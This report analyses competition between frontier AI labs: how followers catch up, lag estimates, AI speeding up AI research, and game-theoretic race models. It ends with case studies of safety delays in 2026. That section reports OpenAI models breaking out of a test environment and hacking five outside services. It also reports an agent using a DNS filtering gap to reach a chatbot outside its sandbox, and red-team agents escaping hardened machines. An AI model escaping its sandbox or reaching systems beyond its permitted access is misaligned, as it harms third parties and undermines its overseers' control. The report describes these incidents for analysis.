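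A follower can also train on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. The follower sends the stronger model a large number of problems, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This costs much less than discovering by trial and error what a good answer looks like. Leading labs forbid distillation in their terms of use and try to detect it. Outsiders cannot distil a model that a lab uses only internally, so the leader has some control over k.

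Cheaper hardware helps a follower catch up only if the follower was limited by money and the leader is limited by something else, because the leader can also buy the cheaper chips and use them to advance the frontier. Any given capability still becomes cheap quickly. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research.

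Open weights limit how far behind a new developer starts, because the developer can download a strong model and train it further instead of paying for pretraining. By August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to a count that Xu and colleagues cite. Starting from someone else's weights gets a developer close to the best open-weight model but not past it, at least without a good deal of original work. The supply of open models also depends on developers choosing to publish them. Meta, which had given away its Llama models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI had moved slightly the other way in August 2025, when it published two smaller models.

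### A crowded leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring catching up directly. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those of chess players, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and the analysis uses eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

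In one theory of how labs compete, each lab divides its investment among several capabilities and tries to win as many comparisons as possible. Under this theory, labs that turn investment into capability in similar ways tend to produce similar models. If one lab finds it cheaper to improve at coding and another at writing, they may specialise. Diminishing returns let the weaker lab catch up, because it can still make easy improvements that the leader has already made.

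For each new model release, Raman and colleagues then compared the developer's improvement in each category with how far it had been behind its best rival there. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, after adjusting for each developer's usual performance in that category and the general progress that quarter. The relationship was positive for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to study. It held when the researchers controlled for overall strength, and measurement noise did not seem to explain it.

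The coefficient of 0.48 is a rate per release, unlike the k of 0.5 in the example above. A developer that releases two models a year would close about 73% of its gap to a leader that did not improve. The coefficient also mostly reflects labs fixing their own weak spots, which is easier than overtaking a lab that is better at everything. The study does not show why labs improve where they are weak, and its data could not separate the leaderboard's effect from other changes over the same period.

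Over the whole period, from July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, over the twentieth by 61% and over the fiftieth by 66%. Several of these models could have come from the same lab, so Raman and colleagues also counted developers. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

The models did not become interchangeable, however. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either stronger in every quarter than its overall strength would predict, or weaker in every quarter. Anthropic was consistently weaker in the English category than its overall rating implied, and Cohere was stronger in creative writing. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively good at writing and long conversations and relatively poor at coding and mathematics. These differences first grew and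 later shrank, but they persisted. A lab might therefore be six months ahead in coding and behind in something else, and could delay public access only to the capabilities where it leads.

Usage also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, the marketplace for developers. Models rated within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the tokens that Raman and colleagues could match to a rating. The number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same level of concentration rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This is hard to reconcile with a market tipping towards one firm, although OpenRouter covers only part of the market and chooses the model automatically for some requests.

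I would not read the crowding as proof that capabilities are converging, and there is a reason for doubt in how the ratings work.

Ratings based on votes measure which answers people prefer. Once most models answer everyday questions well, voters can hardly tell them apart, so the ratings would move closer together even if the leader's advantage had not shrunk on problems that few voters pose.

### How many months behind

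Tests with right answers avoid some of that difficulty. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long ago the best closed models reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. The British government's AI safety institute made a similar estimate for cyber capabilities, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and distinguishes those with public questions from those with secret ones.

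| Followers | What the estimate covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI's index, October 2025 | about 3 |
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Open-weight models | Cyber capabilities, British institute, August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 |
| Open-weight models | Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
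| Open-weight models | Public benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 |
| Open-weight models | Private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 |
| Chinese models | Epoch AI's index, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates understate how far the followers are behind. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and some of those questions enter training data by accident. A model that lags by four months on a general index could therefore lag by more on unfamiliar work. The figure for Chinese models is also older than most of the others, since the most recent American model in Epoch AI's comparison dates from December 2025. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American.

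Converting between units and months is less exact in practice than in the example. The four-month lag of early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on the index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier may have been moving faster than usual in 2026, or the gap may look shorter in months because the frontier rises in jumps when a lab releases a new model.

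These open-weight lags are better read as an upper limit on the L that limits a single lab's delay, because the leader's nearest rival is usually another closed lab, which may be only weeks behind. But the estimates compare released models, and a lab that has been using a better model internally for two months is further ahead than its releases show, unless its rivals have been doing the same.

The table shows no clear sign of a runaway lead. The estimates on Epoch AI's general index rose from three months to four, too small a change to mean much. The model predicts a steady lag when k exceeds a. But a steady lag is weak evidence that k exceeds a, because the lag in months can also level off when a exceeds k, and because feedback that began only in 2026 would hardly show yet.

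### AI that speeds up AI research

The feedback most likely to have changed recently is the use of models to build their successors. If a better model makes its owner's researchers faster, and rivals have only worse models, then a rises. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, and research, which includes deciding what to try. AI has improved quickly at engineering. On a benchmark that tests whether AI can reproduce research results, systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

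Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work. The figures show that Claude's role is growing fast, but not how much faster the work gets done. Claude might be leading the easier quarter of the work, or projects that nobody would have bothered with before.

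Measures of code have a similar weakness. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to test. If writing code took no time, the researcher could at most double the number of ideas tested, however much more code they produced. Kwa makes assumptions of this kind about how far coding can substitute for other work in an analysis of Anthropic's coding figures. Some METR colleagues disagree with the analysis.

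Researchers also disagree about how much AI progress, which depends on compute as well as staff, would speed up if staff worked faster. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would require an effect on productivity about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the gain was fourfold, and interprets Anthropic's statement to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times faster to double the pace. It guesses that five times faster would be enough. If the relationship follows a simple power law, a true fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.3 times as fast under the 40-times figure and 1.8 times as fast under Redwood Research's.

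To measure the progress itself, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

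Google DeepMind gave two accounts, about six weeks apart, of whether AI was speeding up its work. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. It attributed the above-trend score of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

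Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab might need increasing help from AI just to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI would then be a major factor in progress even though progress had not sped up. Kavukcuoglu also used the phrase "major factor" in an interview, and it has no precise meaning. The October report is better evidence about speed because it relies on a measured trend, though an index that combines many skills could miss an acceleration in the few that matter most for research.

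The value of a depends on how much extra speed a lab gets from having a *better* model than its follower. A speed-up at one lab doesn't measure this by itself, because a boost that every lab gets at the same time leaves the lead unchanged. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of a, assuming a follower gets the same help once its own models are as good. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 12 units a year and now gains 1.9 times as many, or about 23. AI accounts for 80% of the 11 extra units, which is nearly 9. Models that were 23 units better therefore added nearly 9 units a year of speed, so a is about 0.38. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, a would be about 0.23.

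Both values are below the invented k of 0.5, but the calculation assumes the acceleration came all at once. If it built up evenly through the year, the speed at the end would be higher than the average, and both values of a would double, to about 0.76 and 0.46. The higher value would be enough to tip the market, and the lower one would fall just short. Google DeepMind's October report would imply a value of a close to zero. The evidence from 2026 is not enough to determine whether a is above or below k, and k is known only roughly.

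Whether a lab releases its models affects both rates. Rivals can use a released model for some of their engineering work and can try to distil it. A lab that keeps its best model for internal use prevents both, which raises its a and lowers their k.

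## How the prize and the number of rivals affect haste

The third premise is that a lead gives a lab room to wait. A lab three months ahead could spend those months on testing and still release first, or it could use them to get further ahead. Its choice depends on what it would lose by coming second and how close its rivals are. In most formal models of the AI race, concentration encourages patience because it leaves fewer rivals, but some of the exceptions look much like frontier AI.

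### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and much later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

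A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it can equally stand for the size of the prize for coming first. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and the race is strictly winner-take-all.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s₁, the leader's safety level. If it wins with its own safety level s₂, it gets 1 with probability s₂. The follower is therefore willing to cut its safety as far as

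s₂ = (1 − e)s₁

and no further. To overtake the leader, it has to be less safe by more than Δ, which means going below s₁ − Δ. The leader is secure if the follower would refuse to go that low:

s₁ − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s₁, or s₁ ≤ Δ/e.

The leader has no reason to give up more safety than it must, so it chooses s₁ = min(1, Δ/e), which is also the paper's result.

With the prize e at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety level below 0.2, and its expected payoff would then be less than the 0.2 it expects from losing. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8. If e rises to 1, the same two leads give safety levels of 0.2 and 0.4. Halving the prize therefore raises the safety level as much as doubling the lead.

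The calculation assumes that both teams choose at the same time. Suppose instead that a team with a lead of 0.1 could publicly commit to a safety level first. With e at 0.5, winning the race would be worth only 0.2 to it. If it committed to complete safety, the follower would win at a safety level of just under 0.9, and the leader's expected payoff would be almost 0.45. A lab with a small lead may therefore do better by not defending it, if it can credibly commit to that.

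### More teams and more information

Once the teams know the gap in capability between the top two, Δ, the leader's safety depends only on Δ and e. The number of teams matters because with more teams, the second-best is likely to be closer to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, so the average gap is µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five.

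They also vary what the teams know. The figures below come from their formulas, with e at 1 and µ at 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, 2 teams | Risk of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk in every row, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than precautions. If µ is 10, the risk in that case falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

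Information about where teams stand usually adds to the danger too. A team that doesn't know its position gains little on average by cutting safety, but a leader that knows a rival is just behind must cut safety or lose. When both e and µ are low, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. The general result counts against proposals such as Anthropic's to publish measurements of progress inside the labs, at least if labs choose their precautions once and never revise them. Labs can revise them, and in newer models that allow for this, openness reduces the danger.

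### Whether the leader hurries more than its challengers

Economists have studied a similar question about patents: will a firm that already dominates a market spend more on the next invention than a challenger? In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that it would. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year, but if a challenger patented a rival technology, each firm would earn $4 billion. The patent is worth $4 billion a year to the challenger and $6 billion to the monopolist, so the monopolist would buy the technology just to keep it from the challenger.

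In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) reached the opposite conclusion, that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time. The two results differ because Gilbert and Newbery assumed that spending reliably produces the invention. Suppose a new product would earn $12 billion a year and make the incumbent's old $10 billion product worthless. If someone is certain to invent it next month, the incumbent will lose its old income whoever wins, so winning is worth as much to it as to the challenger. But if the invention might take years, the incumbent keeps earning $10 billion a year until then. Hurrying would bring it only $2 billion a year more, compared with $12 billion for the challenger.

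AI research involves both kinds of spending. The result of a larger training run is fairly predictable, while a new method may never work. By Reinganum's reasoning, a leading lab has only a weak incentive to be patient about new methods, because its current model will probably be out of date within months anyway, leaving few old profits to protect. When a known rival is weeks from the same result, the leader is closer to Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist and has a strong incentive to move first.

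Their result also requires that nobody can sell the patent afterwards, as Salant (1982) pointed out in a comment on their paper. If patents can be sold, a challenger that is better at research always wins the patent and can then sell it to the incumbent. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a small lab that finds a new method and sells itself to a larger one.

A lead can also end a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* reviews some models in which progress depends on spending and not on luck, and a firm that is even slightly ahead can behave like a monopolist because its rival knows it can't win. In other models it reviews, past research doesn't affect a firm's chance of success today, so nobody gets ahead and everyone competes hard until the end. Leaders in AI seem to be somewhere in between, because rivals can recover part of a lead but not all of it.

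In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) concludes that when inventors can prevent copying, firms in competitive markets generally have more reason to innovate than a monopolist. Without that protection, the monopolist generally has more reason to innovate, because a firm with many rivals gets only a small part of the benefit. For example, a method that makes a model 10% cheaper to run is worth more to a lab with a billion users than to one with ten million. Because rivals copy most AI methods fairly soon, a more concentrated industry might well do more research.

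### Fierce competition between near equals

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found in *Competition and Innovation* that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. They studied 311 firms in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994, measuring innovation by patents weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation peaked at a profit margin of about 5%. The pattern held when they used privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the competition authority to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused.

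Their explanation depends on how close the firms are in technology. Two equal firms earn little when they compete fiercely, so each is keen to get a step ahead. A firm that is behind has less reason to innovate, because catching up would only bring it into a market with thin margins. Suppose a leader keeps half of its revenue as profit and followers cannot copy for free. By the paper's formulas, moving from full collusion between equals to no collusion makes equal firms innovate 41% faster and followers 20% more slowly. Competition therefore speeds up innovation in an industry of near equals and can slow it in one with a clear leader.

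Every industry in the model has exactly two firms, and only the intensity of their competition varies, so the curve is not evidence about the effect of the number of firms, though it is often read that way. The curve is also hard to apply to AI because a lab that loses money, as OpenAI did in 2025, has a negative margin, while the lowest margin in the model is zero, under perfect competition. The model's distinction between equals and followers does carry over to AI. Frontier labs are close together, so fierce competition should make them move faster.

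People don't always give up when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in a two-player race and found that falling behind led them to develop less safely. Real labs have boards, investors and months to think, so the experiment may be weak evidence of how they would behave.

### Adding a lab, or making the prize more decisive

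*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effects of the prize and shared danger. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to making models more capable. The labs are in a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time, but also delays the prize and makes a rival more likely to win it.

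| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months |
| Four labs | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months |
| Three labs, arriving first matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months |
| Three labs, arriving first matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months |
| Three labs under one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |

Gan assumes the 50% figure to set how decisive the contest is. Gan also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, taken from a published scenario. The comparisons between rows are more informative than the numbers. Making the prize half as decisive slows three labs slightly more than removing one of them does.

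The effect of adding labs depends on whether the industry's total danger grows with their number. Gan first assumes that, at any given speed shared by all labs, the total stays the same, so each lab is responsible for a smaller share as labs are added. Each new rival also intensifies the competition. Together, these effects mean a lab requires a larger reduction in danger before it will accept another month's delay. Measured as cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, the required reduction is 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four.

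Gan then assumes that each lab adds the same amount of danger, however many labs there are. By Gan's formula, the required cut is 0.075 with two labs, 0.083 with three, 0.080 with four and 0.075 with five, so five labs are no hastier than two. The overall risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, simply because more labs are doing dangerous work.

In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own computing power, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), the firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to end up worse off. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but with few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because some of the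 extra goes to safety. A merger that leaves each remaining firm with more chips could therefore shorten the race and still lower the risk.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Any delay in publishing restores some of the competition, and the findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The leading labs now keep their best methods secret, so they are far from this case.

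### When danger makes rivals stop

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can watch and respond to each other. Each firm decides when to stop advancing the technology for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they advance the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but never beyond a ceiling. The ceiling is higher when market share depends more on being ahead. With the values from one of the paper's illustrations, the firms stop after 1.0 units of progress if the market is always split evenly, and somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units if shares respond moderately to a lead.

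Two firms may race forever if each learns only slowly that the other has stopped, even though racing forever makes disaster certain. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps racing. Information makes this race safer, unlike the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team chooses once and cannot respond to a rival's restraint.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can pause and restart. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. At low levels of danger, both firms race. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader may go some distance ahead and then pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.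 Hidden capabilities make pausing harder to sustain, which matters because labs use new models internally before releasing them.

These models are mostly about how fast labs develop AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) looks at release instead. Two firms can each release an AI model now or wait and test it privately. Releasing first wins a larger market share, but also shows everyone whether the technology is safe. If the two AI models are similar, each firm would like the other to go first and take the risk.

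When the risk of the technology being unsafe is low, both firms may release too early. At a higher risk, one or both wait for the other to find out whether it is safe, even when their joint profits would be higher if both released. At a still higher risk, neither releases, which is also what they would choose if they decided jointly. Having a rival can therefore delay a release, an effect that models with a single race to the finish leave out. The delay requires private testing to be fairly uninformative, because a lab with informative tests learns little more by watching its rival's customers and has less reason to let the rival go first.

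### Finish lines, customers and a shared disaster

A critique in Lawfare objects that competition in AI has no finish line. Knowledge leaks, so racing ahead often helps rivals, and AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. This seems largely right about the market so far, and these conditions lower e. In the example with a lead of 0.2, lowering e from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

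However, a race does not need a fixed end if each release is a smaller contest for the next year's customers. Recursive self-improvement might also create something close to a finish line, if a large enough lead keeps growing even against a faster rival. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists, but labs and investors that believe it does will still hurry.

Customers are another possible restraint, since an unsafe product should lose sales. How much they restrain labs depends on how spending on safety affects speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a race to the bottom requires money spent on responsible development to add less to speed than money spent elsewhere, though it may still add something. Where it adds at least as much, a lab can be careful without falling behind. For example, training a model to follow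 instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the pressure to release has produced better tools for alignment, or making models do what people intend.

That argument works best for harms that buyers notice. A company whose coding agent deletes its files will change suppliers. It has much less reason to leave if the model also helps a stranger attack a hospital, or if the developer skipped a test for rare but catastrophic failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI companies with drug makers, which face strict approval, liability and buyers who strongly prefer proven products. AI customers find safety hard to judge and may choose on features. Without liability or outside testing, commercial pressure will probably improve everyday reliability far more than it reduces the largest risks.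 Askell and colleagues warn that if this pressure works too strongly against safety, firms could cut responsible development until winning is barely worth it even for the winner.

Self-interest may not restrain firms even if a disaster would hurt them all. *Racing to the Precipice* gives every team zero after a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, and the teams still cut their safety. Each team gets the whole benefit of going faster but bears only part of the added danger. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out of the race would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

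Shared danger restrains firms if it is large enough and they can see each other's restraint, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Both firms in that model agree on how large the danger is, but the real labs do not. If any lab can restart the race, the least worried one sets the speed. Having fewer labs helps because it reduces the chance that one has an unusually low estimate of the risk.

### When fewer labs means less haste

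Greater concentration can raise or lower the leader's safety level. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, and e is 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety level is 0.4. If the leader buys the runner-up and closes it down, its lead grows to 0.3 and its safety level rises to 0.6. If the second and third labs merge instead and together reach 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. Either merger leaves two labs, and an antitrust authority would record higher concentration.

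Concentration slows a race when it removes the leader's closest rivals, or when it stops a limited supply of chips from being split among many labs that each put speed first. This effect is stronger if second place still brings a large reward and the remaining labs agree that the danger is serious. Concentration hastens a race when it replaces a clear leader and several weaker labs with two near equals, or when the prospect of monopoly makes the prize larger. A larger firm also has more to gain from research than a small one when imitation is easy.

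Frontier AI in 2026 has only a few labs, but they are closely matched, and their investors are paying for a large future prize. According to the theory, a leader in that position has little reason to wait. It would have more reason to wait if its lead were longer or the prize were smaller. Shrinking the prize may be easier, for instance by letting customers switch more easily to a lab that arrives later.

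## What one leading lab can delay on its own

According to the theory, a lab with close rivals has little reason to wait, but OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on safety grounds in the second half of 2026. Under the min(d, L) rule, a lab that waits d months delays public access by d or by its lead L, whichever is shorter. The rule fits some older cases fairly well.

### GPT-2, GPT-4 and ChatGPT

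In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable prose, but published only its smallest version for fear that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, but two computer scientists from Brown University had published a replica of the full-size model in August. OpenAI waited nine months, but the replica limited the effective delay to about six. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called holding back models such as GPT-2 a "misplaced worry", according to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*, and prefers to release systems and learn from how people use them.

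OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. No other lab released a comparable model until about a year later, so the public waited the full seven months. Caution accounts for only part of the delay, because OpenAI spent some of it on ordinary product work that it would have done anyway.

Google and Anthropic delayed public access to their conversational models only until a third lab, OpenAI, was ready to release one. In 2022 Google had a model called LaMDA and Anthropic had an early version of Claude, but neither company had opened its model to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google then had to hurry, and about ten weeks later it announced its answer, Bard, with a promotional demonstration that contained a factual error. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

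### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out about the Hugging Face attack for a week. On August 7, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

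OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses. The company first halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then resumed them one by one as it secured them. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also suspended its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while smaller runs continued. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products also continued.

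The disruption lasted longer than the two weeks. In August, OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28, but the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

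OpenAI released Astra "a certain number of weeks" later than planned, a spokesperson told Fortune, partly because of the pause and partly because of extra safety work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. When OpenAI launched Astra in early September, it at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In November it similarly limited a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

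The effective delay was therefore between zero and a few weeks for most of what Astra can do. If customers could already buy an equally good model from Anthropic or Google in August, the delay only limited their choice of supplier. Comparing Astra's launch scores on each skill with those of every model on sale a month earlier would narrow the range.

The second pause followed a smaller escape. On September 20, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filtering of DNS requests, the lookups that turn web addresses into numbers, and used it to contact a public chatbot outside its sandbox. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its newest generation of models, and any use of them with tools. According to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it also decided never to restart the affected training run and to begin a new one with more alignment work. ChatGPT and the service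 for developers kept running as usual.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the escape, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime, it used teams of AI agents to attack its new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the agents' successes, including escaping from hardened virtual machines and finding new routes to the internet. The pause would affect the public only by delaying a release, and outsiders who never saw the schedule would find an eleven-day delay nearly impossible to detect.

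### Anthropic's held releases and its November measures

According to Claw Times, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because the model could discover security flaws on its own, and offered restricted access instead. Anthropic released a safer version in June, when Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, described the company as "deliberately more conservative", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

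Restricted access of this kind delays a capability for some people but not others, so that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. A two-month delay could help a great deal if software companies use it to fix their products, and very little if they don't, so the length of a delay is a poor measure of its value.

On November 30 Anthropic announced three further measures, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, sets out:

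- It will begin pretraining its next models in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.
- It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. Some launches slipped as a result.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving future ones.

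Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance the frontier to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens in earlier months. Models already on sale are unaffected (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei attributed the pretraining delay to a higher safety standard, not to any incident.

Only the hold on general releases directly delays what the public can use. Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough to end the hold, so d is open-ended and L alone sets the limit. Customers who wanted the delayed models got them later or will get them. Whether they had to wait for the models' capabilities depends on what OpenAI and Google were selling at the time.

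The pretraining delay concerns a model that does not exist yet. If training had begun in November, the model would probably have reached customers some time in 2027, so it is too early to tell whether they will get it late. The 14-day wait slows Anthropic's internal use of AI to build better AI, but has no direct effect on when a finished model goes on sale.

### Delays with other causes

A lab can also be late because it has no choice. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported this alongside Altman's talk of a safety pause, but the reason was capacity, not safety. A lab also gives up little by withholding a disappointing model. In 2025 Meta put off Behemoth, the largest of its Llama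 4 models, after its engineers reportedly struggled to improve it enough.

These cases are not evidence that labs will wait when waiting puts them at a disadvantage, but they are easy to mistake for such evidence because a company that is behind schedule would rather attribute the delay to caution. The useful test is whether the company would have gone ahead sooner if it had considered the model safe.

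OpenAI's August pause partly passes that test. The company had models in training, named the incident, and described the work it stopped. But some of the repairs were unavoidable, since no company can keep running agents that break into other firms' systems. Anthropic's pretraining delay was more voluntary if its chips, data and research plan were ready in November, but outsiders cannot check whether they were.

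Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with employee-like access, could check whether a training run had been ready to start, but they would need permission to publish what they found. In its study of research at Anthropic, METR was allowed to disclose that the company had removed evidence and to describe in general terms what was missing, but not to disclose the evidence itself. The same arrangement would let an evaluator confirm that a run had been ready without revealing anything else about it.

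### From weeks to capability

The length of a pause matters less than how much AI would have improved during it. One way to estimate that improvement is METR's time horizon. METR tests models on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a person two hours. It usually does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

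Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If everything at the frontier stopped for d months, the growth forgone would be

2^(d/3.6) − 1.

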